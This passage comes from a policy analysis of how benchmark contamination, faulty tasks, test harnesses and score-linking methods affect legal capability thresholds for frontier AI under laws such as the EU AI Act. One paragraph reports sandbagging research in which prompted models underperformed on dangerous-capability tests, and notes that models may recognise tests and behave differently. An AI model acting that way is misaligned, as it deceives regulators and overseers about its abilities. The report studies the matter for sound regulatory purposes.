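| Source | Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Models with and without reworded duplicates in their training data, tested on other questions from the same benchmark | 10 to 11 |
| Chen and colleagues | Original and disguised versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks | 6.0 to 14.4 |
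| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | Average over 20 benchmarks, before and after marking every recited question wrong | 1.3 to 16.6 |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | 89 coding tasks, before and after changes to their requirements or starting code | 13.3 and 15.8 |

Each figure has a weakness. Spiesberger and colleagues give the most direct evidence of cause and effect, because they added the duplicates themselves, at their estimate of the natural rate, about 4 in 10,000 training items. But the experiment used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems for which they had found no natural duplicates in Olmo's data, and the effect varied between benchmarks.

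Marking every recited question wrong is too harsh, since the model could have solved some of them without relying on memory. This scoring cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 percent to 3.66 percent, and the lower score is a poor measure of how well the model can program. The 89 modified coding tasks may have been somewhat harder than the originals.

Still, several different methods show effects of around ten points, which can be enough to change whether a law covers a model. If the threshold is 80 percent, a model that would score 72 on unfamiliar questions would score 82 with ten points of inflation, and the law would cover it. With a fixed threshold, the usual error from contamination is therefore that the law covers a model it should not.

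Contamination often affects rankings less than scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect serious contamination, because one model deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark.

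The 47 models were from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and newer models may differ more in how much they have memorised. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked recited questions wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last of the four base models.

Saturation mainly harms relative thresholds, while contamination that affects all models about equally mainly harms fixed ones. Uneven contamination can make a relative threshold fail in either direction. A contaminated model may appear to match the frontier when it does not. If the leading models are contaminated, an equally capable uncontaminated model will appear to lag behind them, so the law will not cover it.

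Some companies now correct for contamination themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 might have memorised, and left those tasks out of its headline scores. This makes sense for research, but a developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could use the same procedure to discard tasks that its model had solved fairly. A regulator would therefore need to control which tasks are excluded. Keeping the tasks private would reduce contamination, but scores can also be inflated in other ways.

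### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

A test can also mark correct answers wrong. Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time even in a benchmark that experts have checked, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that human programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. It then writes a change, which must pass hidden tests. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

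OpenAI found that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each task. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. Developers adopted it widely, and OpenAI used progress on such tasks in its safety policy.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

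- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description did not mention. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One task described a single problem, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

The faulty tasks amount to about 82 of the full 500, or 16.4 percent. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, slightly above the best score at the time. If a law had set its threshold at 85 percent, even a model that was excellent at programming might not have reached it, and the law would then have missed models it was meant to cover.

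Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not explicit in the task description. The model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter, and this information from its training helped it pass.

OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. In one case, Gemini did so from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, on which OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

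The replacement had similar problems. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI put the figure at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. It did so on July 8, 2026, less than five months after recommending the benchmark, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

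Some faults in SWE-bench Pro made tasks too easy. Human reviewers thought that the tests for 9.4 percent of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The scores also suggest that models could pass many of the broken tasks. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones can score at most 70 percent, but the best model scored 80.3 percent. It must therefore have passed some broken tasks through lax tests, memorised details or good guesses.

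Faulty tasks can leave capable models outside the law if their tests are too strict, or bring weaker ones under it if the tests are too lax. The net effect can change as models learn details that help them pass the strict tests.

### The same model under different conditions

The software around a model during a test, called the harness, gives the model instructions and tools, passes back the results of its actions and determines when the run ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. If a law had set a threshold of 50 percent, the choice of harness would have determined whether the law covered this model.

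Extra attempts can change a score even more. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 28.1 percent of tasks on the first attempt and 53.1 percent when it could try again after feedback.

The effects of a new protocol vary between models and tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a cleaned, 642-task version of the benchmark, reports that changing the harness mainly affected cost for three models. One of them, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens (short pieces of text) per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another. In the joint testing exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely helped one model on the Cybench cyber benchmark. A regulator therefore cannot correct for a new protocol by adding or subtracting a standard number of points.

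As harnesses improve, the same model will tend to score higher. A threshold based on older methods will then cover models that the legislature did not expect. Whether that is an error depends on the law's purpose. If ordinary users also have the better tools, the higher score may more accurately reflect what the model can do when they use it. A fixed protocol would stop this drift in scores but become less realistic over time.

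A developer that prefers a low score can cause the opposite error, understating its model's abilities, by testing the model with poor tools or only one attempt. Sandbagging, in which a model is made to underperform deliberately, has the same effect. In an experiment that Eriksson and colleagues cite, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were prompted to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and did so while keeping their scores on harmless ones. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which could hide an ability and leave a model wrongly exempt.

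Outsiders often cannot check how testers obtained a score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, of which only four came with scripts for repeating the results.

### Written tests and laboratory work

A fair and uncontaminated test may still measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues at the JRC reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the problems of AI benchmarks. One of their nine groups of problems is weak construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure what its creators say it measures. They looked for publications that criticise benchmarks, so the review describes possible problems but does not estimate how common they are.

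One model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. Many of the patients already had a drain, and the model's performance fell by more than 20 percent when researchers removed their images.

For frontier-model laws, a more important question is whether a model that answers biology questions well can also help someone do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people).

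The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so, and the difference was not significant. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their strong results on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. They note that leading models were already outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

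The gap may have several causes. Experts write these tests in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching.

The models in the trial may still have helped. The AI group did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

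Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

If a law aims to control models that greatly help novices, a threshold on a written biology test would probably have caught these models too early. But an exemption based on the trial could leave out models that the law should control, because newer models may help novices more, and so may better tools or more practice than the four hours of training that participants received. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Trials of this kind also tend to lag behind the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks.

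### General benchmarks and EU duties

A test may also leave out a dangerous ability. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that matter for systemic risk.

Prandi and colleagues took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the items on the list that it tested. The model's labels largely matched those that human experts had given a sample of 597 questions.

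More than 100,000 questions were about the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact. Only 31 were about offensive cyber skills and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The hallucination figure is large partly because the method could count a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question as a hallucination. The zeros also depend on the choice of benchmarks, since Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and dedicated tests such as Cybench. Their results show that popular general benchmarks are a poor check for specific dangers, but not that better tests are lacking.

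A law that used only these six benchmarks to find dangerous models could miss a model that was excellent at cyberattacks but mediocre at general knowledge, and could flag one that knew a great deal but had no unusual ability to cause harm. This matters less for classification under Article 51 of the AI Act, which does not depend on a particular danger, than it does once a model is in that class and its developer has to assess specific risks.

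## Replacing a test without moving the legal threshold

Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least 60 percent on a certain benchmark, and the regulator replaces that benchmark with a harder one. Keeping the figure at 60 percent would raise the legal threshold, because a model would need more capability to reach it. Some models that the law covered would become exempt without anyone having decided to exempt them. To avoid this, the regulator must find the score on the new test that indicates the same capability as 60 percent on the old one.

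A regulator can carry a legal threshold over from an old test to a new one by running one well-known model on both, combining several tests into a single score, or borrowing statistical methods from school examinations. All of these methods need at least one model that has been run on both tests.

### Reference models

A reference model is a named AI model whose measured performance sets a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold on the old test is 60 percent, and a regulator chooses Model R because it scores exactly that. When the old test needs replacing, the regulator runs Model R on the new one, with the same tools, instructions and number of attempts that other models will get. If Model R scores 35 percent, the new threshold is 35 percent, which still means "at least as capable as Model R".

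The new threshold is only as precise as the new test. On 500 questions, a score of 35 percent has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points under the textbook formula, so another set of similar questions could easily have put the threshold at 33 or 37 percent. Running Model R several times averages out chance variation in its answers, but only a longer test reduces the error from the choice of questions.

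The new threshold also depends on Model R's particular strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. If Model R were unusually good at programming and the regulator moved from a general test to a programming test, the new threshold would be too high. Averaging the scores of several models with similar overall capability would reduce this problem.

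Contamination can have the opposite effect. A reference model from 2024 cannot have trained on questions written in 2026, but later models may have. If training on the questions inflated their scores by ten points, the law would cover some models that are no more capable than Model R.

The new test must also be at a suitable level of difficulty for Model R. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor, GPT, would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. The regulator can't set a usable threshold if the reference model scores close to zero, so a replacement has to be ready before the reference model falls too far behind the tests in use.

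The reference model may also disappear. Companies run many leading models only on their own servers and can withdraw them at any time. The old scores would survive, but nobody could run the model on a new test. A regulator could prepare for this in several ways:

- It could require the developer to keep a working copy, or to deposit one with a public body. That body would then have to protect a valuable model from theft.
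- It could choose an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. This works only if such a model exists near the intended threshold.
- It could appoint a successor while the old reference model is still available, by running both on the same tests. Each handover adds some error.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists a panel of open-weight models, retested repeatedly, as a recurring feature of proposals for better measurement. Such a panel would need new work, because none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample had a result on one of the best-known measures of progress, the "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

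A law would also have to identify the exact version of the model. "GPT-4o" is not specific enough, since OpenAI released several versions under that name. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* lists the August and November 2024 versions separately.

### The JRC's basket of tests

A single test gives a narrow picture of a model, so in their study for the JRC, Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed that the regulator use a basket of six tests. They calculated an example with the first four, using GPT-4o as an arbitrarily chosen reference model. The last column of the table below shows an invented model.

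| Test | Content | Weight | GPT-4o | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions with ten answer options | 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.75 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 3.27 | 0.439 | 0.50 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a set of mathematics problems | 2.30 | 0.476 | 0.70 |
| HumanEval | Programming tasks | 1.98 | 0.902 | 0.90 |
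| SWE-bench Verified | 50 of its 500 software repair tasks | Not in the example | – | – |
| MLE-bench | A "lite" selection of machine-learning engineering tasks | Not in the example | – | – |

The weights come from principal component analysis (PCA), a method for summarising many columns of numbers in a few. Hobbhahn and colleagues made a table with a row for each of 33 models and a column for each test. They rescaled the columns to have an average of zero and the same spread. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as a measure of general capability.

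The four adjusted columns contributed almost equally, with shares of 23 to 26 percent. The weights in the table differ more because they apply to unadjusted scores. One percentage point on GPQA-diamond counts most because the models' scores on that test were the least spread out.

If P, G, L and H stand for the scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, the formula is:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

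For the invented model, this gives 1.95 + 1.635 + 1.61 + 1.782 − 5.25, or about 1.73. The threshold is GPT-4o's score, 0.99, so the model has high-impact capabilities under this method. Nine of the 33 models in the example, including GPT-4o, reach the threshold.

The published formula uses rounded weights, which give GPT-4o a score of 0.98, just below the threshold that its score is supposed to define. A regulation would need to give the weights to more decimal places or round the threshold in the same way.

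The scale also has a ceiling of 4.90, which is the score of a model that answers every question correctly (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25). The best model in the example, o3-mini, already scored 3.11 with data from early 2025. That was 2.11 points above GPT-4o and only 1.79 below the ceiling, so the scale could not have measured another improvement of the same size. Combining tests does not prevent saturation, and the regulator still has to bring in harder ones.

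To replace one test in the basket, the regulator would run the whole group of models on the new test, recalculate the weights and calculate GPT-4o's new score. That score would become the threshold, because the figure of 0.99 only has meaning in the original formula, where zero is the average of the 33 models. The basket therefore needs a reference model too, and the regulator needs access to enough other models to run the new test on.

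Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a simpler version that takes a plain average of the test scores. GPT-4o averages 63.8 percent and the invented model averages 71.3 percent, so the result is the same. Developers and courts would find this version easier to check, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expect it to lose little accuracy.

### Screening out weaker models

Running all six tests on every model would be wasteful, so the JRC proposal screens models in stages. The percentages are only illustrative.

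1. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro does not have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40 and 45 percent.
3. Those still in the process take the other tests, and the regulator calculates the combined score.

In the example, the first stage removes 19 of the 33 models. Neither stage removes any of the nine models that reach the final threshold.

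Screening could still change the outcome for other models. If the invented model scored 30 percent on GPQA-diamond instead of 50, its combined score would be 1.07, above the threshold, but it would fail the 40 percent minimum. The study's summary suggests that one poor result is enough for an exemption, but the wording of the second stage could also mean that a model must fall short on both tests. Under the first reading, a developer that wanted to avoid the law would only have to make its model underperform on one test.

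The screening percentages belong to particular tests, so the regulator would have to convert them as well whenever it replaced one of those tests.

### How stable the basket is

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the models' ranking changed when they altered the data. This statistic compares the order of every pair of models and equals 1 if no pair changes order.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
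|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four tests removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two of the four tests removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.81 |

With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that only about 23 pairs changed places. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider the method robust enough for practical use. For a legal threshold, however, whether any model changes places with the reference model matters more than how many pairs change.

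Mistral Large scored 0.94 in the example, just below GPT-4o. If a regulator dropped HumanEval as saturated and kept the other three weights, Mistral Large would move slightly above GPT-4o. The law would then cover it, even though neither the model nor the reference point had changed. No other model would cross the threshold. Two extra percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have had the same effect.

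The data also contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama-2-7b, a small and much older model, has a MATH-level-5 score of 73.3 percent, far above GPT-4o's 47.6. An error in one row affects other rows too, because every model in the table influences the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

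### Linking tests with item response theory

Linking uses statistical methods to place scores from different tests on one scale. The most common methods for AI come from item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed for educational testing. IRT estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a high score on an easy test does not count for more than a moderate score on a hard one.

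Epoch AI uses a version of this for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts AI models and whole benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small improvement in capability around that point adds many percentage points, but very weak models all score close to 0 percent and very strong models all score close to 100 percent.

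Epoch AI lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for two benchmarks. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a law set its threshold at 60 percent on WeirdML and the regulator wanted the equivalent score on ARC-AGI.

The first step is to find the capability that goes with the old threshold. For a score s, the equation rearranges to:

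C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

With s = 0.6, this is 145.4 + 0.405 / 0.08, or about 150.5. The second step is to put 150.5 into the equation for ARC-AGI. The new threshold is the expected score, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 5.1)), or about 74 percent.

If the regulator had left the figure at 60 percent, the threshold would have fallen to a capability of 147.3, and the law would have covered more models. This would have happened even though the two benchmarks are equally difficult. (The example only illustrates the arithmetic. The two benchmarks test such different skills that a regulator should not replace one with the other.)

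### Why some models must take both tests

To do this conversion, the regulator needs to know the new test's difficulty and slope, which it can estimate from models that have also taken older tests. Suppose two models have capabilities of 140 and 150 on the existing scale, and they score 30 and 70 percent on a new test. Their scores are equally far from 50 percent, so the new test's difficulty is halfway between the two models' capabilities, at 145. The slope that fits both scores is about 0.17. A threshold at 150.5 then corresponds to about 72 percent on the new test.

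If no model had taken both tests, the two could not be placed on the same scale. The equation uses only the difference between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, so adding 10 to the new test's difficulty and to the capability of every model that took it would not change the predicted scores. No one could tell from the scores whether the new test was hard or the models that took it were weak.

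According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its index combines 41 benchmarks and analyzes their results together. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included, because scores near the extremes give little information about its exact capability. Epoch AI reports a single figure for each model, along with a range of plausible values.

The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting the reference models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

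However, a law could not safely refer to "150 on the ECI". Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new data can slightly change a model's score even when its own results stay the same, and that Epoch AI may change the two fixed points in future. If the law used a dynamic reference to the index, a model could cross the threshold because of other companies' results.

A regulator can limit this by freezing the older estimates. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues first calibrate a base group of benchmarks on a set of reference models. They then add new benchmarks one at a time, estimating only the new questions' properties and holding the earlier ones constant. This keeps old thresholds where they were, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original estimates.

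### Test equating in education

Examination boards face a similar problem when they write a new exam each year, and they use the same basic solution. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that they usually link the two exams through questions that appear in both or people who take both.

Giving the old and new tests to the same test taker works better with AI models than with students. A student may get tired or learn from the first test, but researchers can run an unchanged model on both tests from the same starting point. Using some of the same questions in both tests is riskier with AI, because those questions may leak into training data and become easier for newer models.

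The larger difference is that a new AI benchmark often covers different skills from the old one, whereas this year's mathematics paper covers much the same material as last year's. Costa makes this point about MMLU-Pro, which has different questions and more answer options than its predecessor, MMLU, and requires more reasoning. Linking scores on two such tests predicts how a model would do on one from its result on the other, but the scores aren't interchangeable the way scores on two versions of the same exam are.

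### One scale or several

The basket and the index both summarize a model's capabilities in one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it works fairly well in their data. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in actual results.

The single number describes specialised models less well. Epoch AI applied PCA to the data behind its index and found that the first component captured about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models. In the JRC example, the general score also captured only part of the variation, 69 percent, and the next component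 captured another 18 percent.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. A single deep ability may improve performance on almost everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers may improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation.

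A regulator can rely less on a link between different kinds of test if they measure separate abilities. The relation between mathematics and cyberattack skills, for example, would then depend on what developers currently choose to work on. If a company later trained a model mainly for cyber tasks, its mathematics score would understate the danger. A general scale would also miss this model, because strong results in one field count for only part of the total.

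Separate scales for each kind of danger would be safer. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes scales for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. The general index contained almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 for the cyber scale. These scales can show that a model is unusually strong in one field. But Epoch AI adjusts them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they are unsuitable for tracking progress within a field over many years, as a long-lived legal threshold would require.

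A test with several scales also needs a rule for combining them. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the JRC, measures four broad cognitive abilities to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and compares different ways of averaging the scores. If a model scored 0.9 in three areas and 0.3 in the fourth, its ordinary average would be 0.75, its geometric mean 0.68 and its harmonic mean 0.60. The study leaves the choice open because it depends on how much a weakness in one area should count. For dangerous abilities, a better rule may be that reaching the threshold on any one scale is enough.

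### Which models are in the comparison

A more fundamental objection is that the components PCA finds depend on which models and tests are in the data. The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method, point out that different studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models. PCA and similar methods can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every model in the table can write fluent English, or if none can plan a long experiment, that ability will not appear as a component.

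For a regulator, this means an ability can gain or lose weight because the field has changed. Suppose only a few models can work as agents this year, and next year they all can. The models then no longer differ in this ability, so agentic tests may count for less in a recalculated basket just when the ability has become widespread. The ADeLe Team similarly criticize Epoch AI's index, calling its scale unstable because the models and benchmarks behind it change every few months.

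Their alternative defines 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Raters use a written guide to judge how much of each ability a question demands, and a model's results on those questions give a profile of its abilities. Once raters have rated a new test's questions, the test can be placed on the same scales without a panel of other models.

In an experiment with 15 models, the profiles predicted fairly well which questions from unfamiliar tasks a model would solve, scoring from 0.73 to 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, but the first version dates from March 2025, and the team say much more powerful models have appeared since. The regulator would also rely on the rating guide, and changing that guide could move a threshold just as changing the benchmark can.

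Keeping the original group of models and the original weights would answer part of the objection to PCA, because the threshold would no longer move when new models came out. But the weights would reflect an increasingly old generation of AI.

### Too few shared models

Linking works best when many models have taken many tests, but AI data are seldom that complete. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible combinations. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which IRT was designed. The models' abilities may also be bunched together.

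Costa examined two real changes of test. In the first, METR revised the tasks behind its time horizon, and seven models had results on both versions. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to a roughly 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a wide uncertainty range of just over 2.0 to about 2.6. If the new version had lengthened every result by the same proportion, a doubling on the old scale would also have been a doubling on the new one.

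A regulator that adjusted every score by the same proportion as one reference model's score would therefore have been wrong about models far from that reference. This matters little if the reference model scores exactly at the threshold, because the regulator then needs to convert only that score, but the error could be large if the model scores well above or below it.

The second change was from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, for which Costa had six shared models. The slope of the relation was 0.98 on the logit scale, which the IRT equation uses, so the new test looked like a uniformly harder version of the old one. The slope was 1.31 with ordinary percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. Whether the new test looked uniformly harder therefore depended on the choice of scale, a technical detail that few legislators would notice. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent departure from a uniform shift would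 take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, if the data were otherwise similar. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores could reduce that number.

New tests are particularly difficult because most models do badly on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A regulator that used such an estimate would expect too low a score from a model at the legal threshold, so it would set the new threshold too low and the law would cover too many models. The regulator could wait for more results, but the old test would continue to deteriorate in the meantime.

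The US government already uses similar methods, though not to decide which models a law covers. In 2026, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, used an approach inspired by IRT to estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In a later evaluation of Kimi K3, NIST gave a wider uncertainty range for the model's cyber skills than for those of other models, because the estimate came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. A legal rule would have to specify what happens when such a range includes the threshold.

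How the data are organised can also matter. Ho and colleagues use one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice as much in the fit, even though the questions and answers were the same. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks do not publish them.

### Errors that build up

Every link between two tests is an estimate, so uncertainty about the threshold grows each time a regulator replaces its test. If each link has a standard error of 2 points on Epoch AI's scale and the errors are independent, the combined standard error is 4 points after four replacements (2 × √4) and 6 points after nine. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

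Errors in the same direction add up faster. If each new test's difficulty were overestimated by 1 point, the threshold would be 4 points too low after four replacements, even though nobody had decided to lower it. This could easily happen if the regulator always adopted tests while they were new and most models still did badly on them.

Education researchers carry the uncertainty of each link into later results. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method that does this for question banks that change over time. Before linking, the method discards shared questions whose estimates are unreliable. The paper also warns that treating linking error as independent of other errors gives a misleading estimate of the total error.

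A regulator can shorten the chain by comparing each new test directly with the original reference models. This stops working when those models score close to zero. The regulator could then use a set of reference models from different years, each overlapping with the next, and check whether the direct and indirect comparisons give the same threshold. A difference of several points would be a sign that the scale has drifted.

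### Keeping a threshold and raising it

All these methods are meant to keep a threshold at the same level of capability. A regulator may also want to raise it, for example because too many models have reached the old level or because experience has shown that those models are fairly safe. Statistics can show which models a higher threshold would leave out, but whether to leave them out is a policy decision.

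Replacing a test and moving the legal threshold are easy to confuse when they happen together. In the earlier example, 60 percent on WeirdML corresponded to 74 percent on ARC-AGI. If the regulator announced a new threshold of 85 percent, only the increase from 60 to 74 would come from the change of test. The further increase to 85 would raise the required capability from 150.5 to 153.7, and developers with models between those levels would no longer have any duties. To make the change in required capability visible, the regulator could publish the equivalent score first and then explain any departure from it.

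Changing the reference model has the same effect. In the JRC example, nine of 33 models reached GPT-4o's score. If the regulator had used o1-preview instead, with the same tests, weights and models, the threshold would have been 2.79 and only two models would have reached it. Hobbhahn and colleagues say the enforcement authority should choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds.

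The advice to raise the threshold as models improve suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. If a threshold instead marked a fixed danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, a regulator that replaced the test would have reason to keep the threshold the same.

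## Updates by agencies and the European Commission

Once a regulator has worked out which score on a new test matches the old threshold, a body with legal authority still has to adopt the new test. In the EU, that body is mainly the European Commission. In the United States, it can be an agency if a statute or the president has given it the power. Otherwise, the legislature has to amend the law.

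An agency with the power to update a rule may not use it. The European Commission has not changed the EU's compute threshold, even though governments and independent experts both asked it to.

### Delegated acts in the EU

Changing the AI Act normally takes new legislation, but the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions list the systemic-risk threshold among the parts that the Commission can change itself. The power comes from Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds in Article 51 and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make a change necessary.

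The word "shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission decide when it must act. Article 51(3) sets no date for a review, whereas the Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI every year.

The scope of the Commission's power over benchmarks is also unclear. The word "supplement" suggests adding tests, and since Article 51 names none, the first delegated act on benchmarks would start from an empty list. The Commission could presumably remove a test later by amending its own act. Its power to adopt a benchmark score that stayed fixed for years is more doubtful, because Article 51(3) does not let it change the Act's moving definition of high-impact capabilities.

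Under Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A saturated or badly contaminated test no longer fits that description, which gives the Commission a reason to replace it. The recital does not require the Commission to do so, because recitals help to interpret EU law but do not create duties.

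The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure for a delegated act:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts chosen by each member state. There is no time limit for this stage.
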